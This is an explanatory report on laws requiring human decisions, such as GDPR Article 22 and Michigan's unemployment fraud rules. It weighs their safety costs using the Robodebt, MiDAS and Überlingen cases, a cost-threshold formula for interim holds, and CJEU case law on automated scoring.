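# Unintended safety costs of laws that require a human to make the decision

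## What do laws requiring a human decision say, and why do they exist?

A human-decision mandate is a legal rule that a person must make or approve a given kind of decision. Legislators have put such rules into data protection, welfare, medical and artificial intelligence law, mostly to protect people from wrongful treatment by machines. These rules can also slow or deter automated action that would have prevented harm. Few researchers have measured how often that happens or how much harm results.

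Michigan's unemployment insurance system shows the conflict on a small scale. A computer compares the earnings that claimants report with the wages that employers report. A mismatch may mean fraud, and the state may keep paying until somebody acts on it. But under the Michigan Legislature's *2016 PA 0522* (2016), an employee must review the facts and decide whether the claimant broke the rules on purpose before the agency may find fraud. According to the fiscal analysis in the Michigan Legislature's *Unemployment Insurance Amendments* (2016), this kind of review, which the agency had begun a year earlier, added four or five days to a case and required little extra staff or money.

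A delay of four or five days does little damage here, because the state can try to reclaim the money later. If closing the valve on a leaking gas line required waiting that long for permission, the protection would be worthless. The two cases differ in their time budget, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm.

### What automated protection consists of

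A protective action is any action, such as a shutdown, block or suspension, that stops or limits a hazard. An interim hold is a reversible protective action that lasts only until a person decides.

Monitoring is the continuous automated watch for signs of a hazard. It produces information but doesn't act on it. A shutdown trigger is a condition that engineers set in advance, such as a pressure limit, at which a machine stops without any further decision. In an anomaly response, software detects a departure from the usual pattern, such as a login from a new country followed by a large transfer, and reacts with anything from an alert to a full block. An unusual pattern is generally weaker evidence of a hazard than a breached limit, so an anomaly response is more likely to be wrong.

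A system that decides whether to take protective action can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a protective action taken when there was no hazard, and a missed hazard is a real hazard that no person or system acted on in time. Making a system more sensitive generally reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. The scandals that did most to strengthen the case for laws requiring a human decision all involved false alarms in this sense.

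### Five types of mandate

The best-known mandate is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bans solely automated decisions. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if no person has a real influence on the outcome, so the ban still applies when a clerk signs whatever the screen shows. Avoiding the ban requires meaningful human involvement, which means that somebody with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome takes part. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, read the article as requiring that involvement before the decision takes effect. On that reading, a protective action has to wait for a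 person only if it falls under the ban.

The ban does not apply where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower for special category data, which the GDPR protects most strictly, such as data on health, ethnic origin, or biometrics used for identification. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the GDPR replaces the ban with a different mandate.

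A later-review mandate requires a person to examine the machine's action after it has taken effect, either automatically or on request. Article 22(3) provides for review on request by giving people "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The machine can still act at once, but anyone it wrongly blocks stays blocked until a person reviews the case.

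Prior approval means that a person must agree before an action takes effect. It delays every action it covers by the time the case spends in the queue plus the time the examination takes. Michigan's statute requires prior approval only for the fraud finding, for which an employee or agent "must examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was wilful or intentional. The computer can still flag a claim within a second.

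Requiring that people be able to override a system adds no delay, because the system can act first. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024), for example, says human overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output of the high-risk AI system", where high-risk is the Act's category for systems in certain sensitive uses. An override can still cause harm in another way, if a person wrongly reverses a correct shutdown.

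Some laws reserve a decision for licensed professionals. California's Senate Bill 1120 (2024), which covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, requires that determination to be made "only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional". As with other prior-approval requirements, action has to wait for a person to approve it, but fewer people can give that approval, so the wait may be longer.

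### The scandals behind the laws

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded full repayment, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over an error as small as a missing signature. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. Estimates at the time put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000; the compensation scheme has since recognised more. In 2021, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including as an indicator in software that scored applications for risk. Officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's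 *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told them why the software had given the high scores.

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because it averaged people's income over the year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how the welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. Where the result differed from what the person had reported, the system raised a debt. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income for the next thirteen fortnights. The formula assigns them A$1,000 for every fortnight, so those thirteen reports look false.

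Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's page, gives a figure of 453,000 people affected and A$1.7 billion in asserted debts, with 20,000 notices sent each week at the peak in 2017. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted this finding in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was released. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

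IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reprints a recommendation from the commission that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, plain-language notice that a machine decides, and publication of the rules and algorithms. The recommendation does not ask for a person to approve each debt. The article also includes the remark that there should have been a "human in the loop", but this is a lawyer's interpretation.

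From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) identified unemployment fraud and set penalties of up to four times the overpayment. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. People lost wages, tax refunds and homes, and some went bankrupt, according to Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

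*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the full count of MiDAS fraud findings that the state reversed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. Claimants could still owe money after a reversal, because in most of the reversed cases, the agency reported, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not meant to cheat. The most often cited error rate for MiDAS, 93 percent, comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and covers only the first cases that the state reviewed.

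The gap between 85 and 44 percent is some evidence that investigators helped, although cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Even so, 44 percent is a very poor rate for fraud findings that staff had handled. An interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain it. In 72 percent of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. The staff missed this error, which Robodebt also made, over a longer period.

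Michigan's legislators therefore changed what evidence is required as well as who decides. For benefit years from May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency needs weekly wage figures from the employer before it can establish fraud from unreported earnings. Under a court settlement, summarised in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it must also put off collection while an appeal is pending, so that a mistaken fraud finding does less damage before somebody corrects it.

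People had some part in all three schemes, though often a poor one. Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data. Bad targets and missing information explain some of this, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may explain some too. The cases are a strong argument for meaningful human involvement in fraud accusations, but a much weaker one for requiring only a signature. Waiting a week would have done very little harm in these cases, so they cannot show that the same rule suits a hazard that must be dealt with within minutes.

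### Dignity and accountability

These laws are also meant to protect people's dignity, and accuracy was historically not the main reason for them. Article 22 descends from a provision in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, and Lazcoz and de Hert trace its purpose through the European Commission's drafts. In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and worried about institutions judging people solely by their "data shadow". This argument holds even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the clerk, because the complaint is about having no influence over one's own case. For the same reason, it has little force when an automated action judges nobody, such as closing a valve, though it might apply to suspending a worker's account.

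By 1992 the Commission was also worried that officials might give software's output too much weight because software looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibilities. On this view, the law requires a person in the process so that somebody is accountable for the result. The EDPS accepts this aim but warns against using that person to deflect blame for what the system does. Requiring accountability also seems to leave more room for fast action than protecting dignity does. An engineer who sets a shutdown trigger, documents the reasons and examines each shutdown afterwards can be accountable for it without approving it in advance.

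Later review on request uncovers some kinds of error more than others. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the computer scientist Reuben Binns's argument that people wrongly refused a benefit by a system will contest the decision, while people who wrongly receive one have no reason to. In safety, requests for review will likewise reveal false alarms but leave most missed hazards undetected. An organisation that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to make its system less sensitive.

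### Four routes from a mandate to a safety cost

The obvious way these laws could reduce safety is by causing delay. A person must notice the case, understand it and decide, and if this takes longer than the time available, the harm happens before the decision. The delay of four or five days in Michigan was measured, but the harm such a delay would do in a faster setting is inferred and needs evidence from that setting.

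High case volumes also make human review difficult. If each Robodebt notice had needed half an hour of real examination, 20,000 notices a week would have taken 10,000 hours of work, or about 270 full-time staff. An organisation without that many staff can let the queue grow, which delays decisions, or let reviewers approve cases without reading them. The second option saves time but removes the protection that review was meant to provide, and under Article 22 the decision probably still counts as solely automated. The EDPS describes something close to this in Poland, where employment advisers could override a system that sorted job seekers but had excessive workloads, little training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged overrides.

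A mandate can also reduce safety before any hazard appears, by deterring companies from building automatic protections. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, lists continuing disputes over what counts as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, when a decision is solely automated, and which effects are significant enough. A company that cannot tell whether an automatic block is lawful may choose not to build it, or may build a system that only sends alerts. Of the safety costs, this deterrence is the hardest to measure, because a system that was never deployed leaves no record of the hazards it would have stopped.

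Finally, a mandate can replace a better decider with a worse one. This can happen even without time pressure, since a reviewer with a whole afternoon can still overrule a correct alarm. A mandate can also improve decisions. MiDAS made very bad ones, and replacing it with trained employees was very likely an improvement, but replacing a well-tested shutdown trigger with human reviewers could make decisions worse.

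## When does waiting for a person cause harm?

Whether waiting for a person causes harm depends on how much time the hazard leaves. A reviewer who needs two minutes to notice an alarm, understand it, decide and act can respond in time to a hazard that leaves an hour, but not to one that leaves thirty seconds.

A machine can also do some of these steps and leave the rest to a person. The person's steps then need to fit into the time budget.

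### Reactors, aircraft and computer networks

US nuclear regulation requires a reactor's protection system to act without waiting for a person. Under Criterion 20 of the general design criteria (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A), the system must be designed "to initiate automatically the operation of appropriate systems including the reactivity control systems". CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an unofficial copy, had this wording as of August 2026. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the reactor trip system does this by triggering the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

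The criterion requires the fuel to stay within its design limits during any fault that engineers expect at least once in the plant's life, but it sets no limit in seconds. Criterion 17 gives a sense of the timescale. It requires one of the plant's connections to the outside grid to be available "within a few seconds" of a loss of coolant, so that the core stays cool. An operator could hardly read the instruments, work out what had failed and choose a response in that time.

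Under Criterion 23, if the protection system loses power, it must also fail into a safe state or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. Prior approval has the opposite default, because the protective action doesn't happen if nobody answers.

Automatic trips can fail too. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the trip breakers at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open when the signal came, and operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, according to NRC's *Issue 75*. The operators evidently had enough time to act, which supports keeping a manual switch as a backup but not making the automatic trip wait for the operator. US rules also require pressurised water reactors to have equipment, separate from the trip system and of a different kind, that automatically starts the emergency water supply, according to CustomsMobile. These rules may change, since the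 NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation in September 2026 (gHale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in airliners tells pilots how to avoid a collision but leaves them to fly the manoeuvre. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and recalculates every second how long remains until the closest approach. At high altitude, it alerts the crew when about 48 seconds remain, and at about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which is a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. These figures come from the *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, on the Überlingen collision described below.

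TCAS, the collision avoidance system used on aircraft, is designed on the assumption that the pilot will begin the manoeuvre it instructs within five seconds. Trained pilots can do this because the system has already detected the hazard, assessed it and selected the response, but they have little time for anything more. The standard manoeuvre is a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, so ten seconds of discussion would lose about 250 feet of vertical separation.

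For cyberattacks, the evidence on speed comes mostly from contests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews two contests run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which machines competed without human help. In 2016, the machines found, exploited and patched software flaws in seconds. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found. The contests measured what machines can do under set conditions. They provide only indirect evidence of how long a defender has to respond on a real network, which depends on what the attacker still has to do.

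Ghanem gives three examples of defensive decisions that can't wait: slowing a burst of logins with stolen passwords, diverting a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a website, and cutting off a computer that is sending out stolen data. In the last case, the harm grows every second. If the computer leaks 100 megabytes per second (an invented figure), 30 gigabytes get out in the five minutes a reviewer takes to approve the block.

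### When an immediate hold is worth its cost

A short time budget alone doesn't justify acting before a person decides, because the alarm may be false. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, *H* the harm that builds up while waiting for a person, and *C* the loss from an unnecessary hold that lasts until a person reviews it.

If the system waits, a true alarm costs *H* and a false alarm costs nothing, so the expected loss is *pH*. If the system imposes an interim hold at once, a true alarm does no harm and a false alarm costs *C*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. The immediate hold is better when

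*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*. The hold therefore lowers the expected loss whenever *p* is above the threshold

*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a bank's software flags a possible thief using a customer's account. In this invented example, waiting for a person allows €5,000 of theft if the alarm is true, and a two-hour hold costs the customer €20 in inconvenience if it is false. The hold is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is true exceeds 20 / 5,020, or about 0.4 percent, so it is worthwhile even if 249 out of 250 alarms are false.

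Suppose that the software permanently excludes the customer instead, and that a wrongful exclusion costs €20,000. The threshold rises to 20,000 / 25,000, or 80 percent. If the alarm has a 5 percent chance of being true, the expected loss is €250 from waiting, €19 from the hold and €19,000 from the exclusion, so the alarm justifies the hold but not the exclusion.

| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false (*C*) | Harm from waiting (*H*) | Threshold (*p\**) |
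|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour hold | €20 | €5,000 | 0.4% |
| Two-day hold at the same hourly cost | €480 | €5,000 | 8.8% |
| Permanent exclusion | €20,000 | €5,000 | 80% |

Michigan reviewed the findings that its fraud software had made alone and upheld only about 15 percent of them, which gives a realistic value for *p*. An alarm that is right 15 percent of the time would still justify the two-hour hold in the table. But waiting did little harm in Michigan, and as *H* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100 percent. The formula therefore supports Michigan's decision to make the computer wait.

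An alarm that seems accurate can still have a low *p* if the hazard is rare. Suppose that 100 of every million logins are attacks, and that the software flags 99 percent of the attacks and 1 percent of the ordinary logins. It then raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so *p* is about 1 percent. That is high enough to justify the short hold, but far too low to justify permanent exclusions.

The length of the wait affects the threshold differently for different hazards. If a leak does *h* of damage per minute and a hold costs *c* per minute, a wait of *T* minutes gives *H* = *hT* and *C* = *cT*. *T* cancels, so the threshold is *c* / (*c* + *h*) however long the wait is. Faster review reduces both *H* and *C* but doesn't change which choice is better. In a collision, all the harm comes at one moment. If the person can respond within the time budget, *H* is zero and the system should wait.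 If the person is too slow, *H* is the full harm, and any further delay only increases *C*, the loss from a false alarm.

The rule depends on reliable review. If the reviewer wrongly releases a correct hold, the harm may happen anyway. If the reviewer never comes, the two-hour hold becomes a permanent exclusion, and the right value for *C* is €20,000. Somebody also has to estimate *p*, and later review helps because each reviewed hold adds to the record of true and false alarms.

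The hold must also be reversible. A two-hour freeze on a payment usually is, but it may not be if the payment is for a house purchase due to complete that day. Ghanem makes reversibility the condition for acting at machine speed. He proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the software may take and within what limits, and that people audit those actions afterwards. He argues for this design but reports no trial of it. It does fit the formula, since an action that people can quickly undo has a low *C*.

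The most contestable assumption is that *H* and *C* are comparable. *H* might be an injury to a stranger, while *C* is the humiliation of someone the machine wrongly suspects. Adding them up also hides who is harmed. If the false alarms keep falling on the same people, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, an average cost of €20 per hold understates what those people lose. The formula is still useful in such cases because whoever sets the threshold has to state how harmful they think a false alarm is.

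### How many reviewers it takes

Even when one person can decide quickly enough, there may be too many alarms to review. Suppose a system raises 600 alarms an hour and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. That makes 50 hours of work every hour, so the organisation needs at least 50 reviewers on duty at once. Round-the-clock cover takes 8,400 hours of work a week, or 210 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting the extra staff needed to cover breaks and holidays.

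Fifty is also a minimum because alarms tend to come in bursts, and a team with no spare capacity can't clear the backlog afterward. The worst burst may come from an attack, in which case the team would have its longest queue when it most needs to respond quickly.

With 25 reviewers, the team can clear 300 alarms an hour, and the queue grows by another 300. An alarm that arrives ten minutes into the shift has to wait ten minutes, and one that arrives after an hour has to wait an hour. Under prior approval, there is therefore no protection for most of the day against a hazard with a time budget of ten minutes, even though every reviewer is competent and working hard. Halving the time per case would let the team keep up with new alarms, but this helps only if two and a half minutes is enough for a real examination.

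Interim holds still require staff to review them, but they change whom a backlog harms. It harms the people a true alarm would have protected if the system must wait for approval, and the people wrongly blocked if the system acts first. At *p* = 1 percent, 594 of the 600 people blocked each hour are blocked wrongly. An organisation that can't afford enough reviewers could reduce the number of false alarms instead, which saves staff time under either rule.

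### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The planes' collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) had issued instructions to move in opposite directions, but an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev crew to do the reverse of its TCAS instruction.

The BFU reconstructed the last minutes from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Both aircraft were under Zurich air traffic control, flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had shut off the main telephone system and, without his knowledge, the collision warnings on his screen. He was also busy with a delayed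 Airbus.

An automated alarm went off about two minutes before the collision, at 21:33:24 UTC, which was early enough to help. But it went off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe, not in Zurich, which was responsible for the aircraft. Staff in Karlsruhe tried eleven times to telephone Zurich and never got through. They didn't contact the aircraft themselves because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before intervening outside their own area. Of all the events in this accident, this comes closest to a protective action that had to wait for a person. The BFU nevertheless thought that a general warning on the emergency frequency would have caused confusion and very probably failed, partly because it couldn't establish whether either crew was listening.

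The Zurich controller had to order a descent by 21:33:49 to keep the required distance between the aircraft. He gave the order a minute late, at 21:34:49, seven seconds after TCAS had announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. The Tupolev crew began to descend. At 21:34:56, just as the controller finished speaking, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS instruction to descend within about two seconds. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the "climb" instruction, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, adding that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. Both aircraft kept descending. At 21:35:24, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster, and the copilot again called it out. The aircraft collided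 eight seconds later.

The controller had older information than the machines did. His radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent at 21:35:24. The Boeing's crew found the radio channel busy and reported the descent 23 seconds after receiving the advisory, but the controller didn't notice the message. No equipment sent the advisories to his screen automatically.

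TCAS can reverse an advisory when a crew does the opposite, but only under certain conditions, including that the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent changes would make pilots trust the system less. A calculation of *C* for a single hold leaves out this loss of trust from false alarms.

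The rules did not make clear whether pilots should obey TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flight standards, described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority". One of its technical annexes warned pilots not to manoeuvre contrary to an advisory, but the BFU thought this warning belonged in the operating rules. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that air traffic control had priority.

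No statute required the Tupolev crew to obey the controller over the machine, so the collision isn't an example of a human-decision mandate causing deaths. Delay wasn't the whole problem either, because the crew reacted promptly to the controller. The collision is better evidence that people need to know in advance whether the person or the machine has priority, because they can't settle it in the last half-minute. It also shows that a person can have the authority to decide but lack information that the machine has. One accident can't show how often controllers are wrong when they contradict TCAS, and staffing mattered too. Skyguide, the company that ran Zurich's air traffic control, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

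Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories even when they conflict with a controller's instructions. ICAO later changed its procedures to require this, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Pilots tell the controller afterwards.

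## Does Article 22 of the GDPR block automated safety action?

Article 22 has no exception for emergencies. If the ban covers a protective action and none of its exceptions applies, the action has to wait for a person to decide, even if the hazard leaves only ten seconds. Whether the ban covers an action depends mainly on what the action does to a particular person. It is more likely to cover freezing a driver's work account, which can cost the driver a day's pay, than closing a gas valve, which doesn't change anybody's rights.

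People don't have to invoke Article 22 for it to apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which describes the Article as "a prohibition in principle". Lawyers call the case SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved. The wording had left room for a milder reading, because the Article gives people a "right" not to be subject to automated decisions, and some rights apply only when people invoke them. That reading would have let a company block first and stop only if somebody objected. Regulators and most scholars had already rejected it, although Lazcoz and de Hert note exceptions such as the legal scholar Luca Tosoni. The text may change, because member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

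### Which actions the ban covers

Under CJEU case law, the ban in Article 22 applies only if three conditions all hold: there is a decision, it was made solely by a machine, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR itself applies only to data about an identifiable person.

Article 22 doesn't cover most industrial safety equipment. A pressure sensor that closes a valve, for example, records nothing about anybody. A camera that stops a robot when somebody steps into its path may record personal data, because the employer may be able to identify the person from the footage or the shift rota. The ban still wouldn't apply to the stop, since halting a robot has no significant effect on the worker. It could apply if the same software also docked the worker's pay for entering the area.

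Article 22 comes closer to applying to automated network security. An IP address, the number that identifies a device online, can be personal data if somebody can link it to a subscriber. A firewall that drops traffic from an address may therefore process personal data, but losing access to one website for an hour rarely has a serious effect on anyone.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The court relied on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, under which a decision "may include a measure". A company can't avoid the ban by describing a block as a technical measure.

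Some automated steps may be too simple to count as decisions under Article 22, though. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, argues that a decision requires some evaluation of personal aspects, so an entry system that only compares fingerprints falls outside. This view is hard to reconcile with guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board later replaced. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) give speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making, even without any profile of the driver.

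The disagreement could matter for security software. A rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords evaluates very little about the customer compared with a model that checks a login against the customer's usual hours, location and typing speed. If the commentary is right, there is a stronger case that the cruder rule falls outside the ban, although it would probably miss a thief who already has the password.

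The Working Party expects a reviewer to consider all the relevant data for human involvement to be meaningful. A company that gives its reviewers twenty seconds per alarm may therefore delay its safety action and still break the law.

Having people set the rules in advance, as Ghanem proposes for cyber defence, almost certainly doesn't count as human involvement either. Nobody assesses the individual case before an automated block takes effect, so the block is solely automated under Article 22. If it seriously affects somebody, it must fall under one of the article's exceptions.

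### How serious the effect must be

In its guidelines, the Working Party says that Article 22 covers only serious effects. Its examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit and refusing somebody entry to a country. An effect can be similarly significant if it greatly changes a person's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes the person from something. The Working Party mentions decisions about credit, health services, jobs and education, but concedes that it is "difficult to be precise" about the threshold. An action that is trivial for most people can also be serious for someone in a vulnerable position.

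A short interim hold is less likely to reach the threshold than a permanent exclusion, but it may still reach it. The Dutch regulator found that Uber broke the ban by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, including temporarily on suspicion of fraud, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The drivers lost their Uber income while they were blocked. Uber has appealed.

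The ban may also apply when little money is at stake. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later CJEU case, C-203/22, in which a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The case was mainly about how much the credit agency had to explain, so it is weak evidence about how much money must be at stake. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that a small sum keeps a refusal outside the ban.

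### When a risk score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but not which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

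The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank wouldn't be able to because it didn't know how the agency had produced the score.

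Companies also buy scores for safety purposes. Suppose a security vendor rates every login to a bank from 0 to 100, and the bank's software blocks nearly everything above 90. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the vendor is probably making a decision about a customer whenever a block affects that customer seriously enough, so it would need its own exception.

An Austrian case shows how hard that may be. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian regulator decided in September 2025 that both companies had made automated decisions. It accepted that the supplier's decision was necessary for entering into a contract. But KSV1870 had neither a contract with the consumer nor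 the consumer's consent, and no law authorised its decision, so the regulator prohibited it from scoring that person for automated decisions without consent.

A security vendor could end up in KSV1870's position while the bank using its score stays within the law. The vendor can avoid this if it works purely on the bank's instructions, because the GDPR then treats the bank as the only controller. A vendor that pools data from many banks in its own model would find it harder to argue that it works this way, but it would need the pooled data to recognise a thief who has already attacked somebody else.

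The ruling also makes human review a less certain defence. Suppose the bank's analysts review 1,000 high scores and block 970 of the logins. They may be approving whatever appears on the screen, or they may be checking properly and finding that the score is usually right. The phrase "draws strongly" fits both cases. An accurate safety score could therefore be more exposed to the ban than a mediocre one that analysts often overrule.

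Courts may not go that far. The score in SCHUFA passed from one organisation to another, and much of the CJEU's reasoning concerned the gap in legal protection that this created. If a bank builds its own detector, a blocked customer can demand an explanation from the bank, so courts have less need to treat the score as a separate decision. However, Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines* that an Amsterdam appeal court had already classed the calculation of "fraud probability scores" for drivers as an automated decision eight months before SCHUFA.

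A score can also have a serious effect before anyone acts on it. Lazcoz and de Hert discuss a 2020 judgment of the Hague District Court on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. The court left open whether SyRI made automated decisions under the GDPR, but it found that submitting a risk report on someone and entering it in a register significantly affected that person's private life. The finding rested on the European Convention on Human Rights, but a similar argument could be made about a list of suspected attackers or dangerous customers.

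A separate 2016 directive on law enforcement governs police use of personal data, including risk scores, and has similar provisions on automated decisions. Biber describes one example, in which software scores the risk that gender-based violence will be repeated and officers then evaluate the score.

Since SCHUFA, much of the development has concerned explanations. According to *Explaining Credit Scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer), the CJEU gave further instructions in C-203/22 on the duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". datenschutz-notizen reports that in September 2025 the Hamburg regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for answering rejected credit card applicants with boilerplate. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's blanket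 reliance on trade secrecy and required it to explain how it weighs each type of data.

When a security system makes the decision, the person asking for the explanation may be the attacker. Telling a thief that a login failed because of where and when it was attempted would help the thief with the next attempt. All three cases concerned creditworthiness, so they don't settle how much a security team could withhold.

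### The exceptions and their gaps

Two parts of the GDPR must permit an automated decision. Article 6 lists the grounds on which an organisation may use personal data, and Article 22(2) gives a shorter list of grounds on which a machine may decide alone. Article 22(4) adds a restriction for special category data, such as health data.

| Ground | Permits using personal data | Lifts the ban | Is enough for health data |
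|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Yes | Yes, if the automated decision is necessary | No |
| Explicit consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, with safeguards |
| Authorising law | Usually, as a legal obligation or public task | Yes, if the law includes safeguards | Only for a substantial public interest |
| Legitimate interests | Yes, unless the person's interests outweigh them | No | No |
| Vital interests (protecting life) | Yes | No | No |

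The last two rows show the main gaps for safety. A company's legitimate interest in keeping intruders out can justify analysing logins, but not letting the software make a decision with serious effects. A hospital may use somebody's data to save a life, but protecting life isn't among the exceptions to the ban.

Network security isn't an exception either. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection, explains that Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to take measures to prevent and respond to security breaches. That duty probably doesn't count as a law authorising automatic blocks, because Article 32 doesn't mention automated decisions, and Article 22(2)(b) requires a law that both authorises the decision and lays down safeguards for the person affected.

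Recital 71 comes closer to a security exception, because it lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion, and ensuring "the security and reliability of a service", as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles, so a company can't rely on it in place of a law passed by the EU or a member state. Lazcoz and de Hert report that member states have used this power in different ways. The same automatic block could therefore be authorised by law in one country but need a different exception in another.

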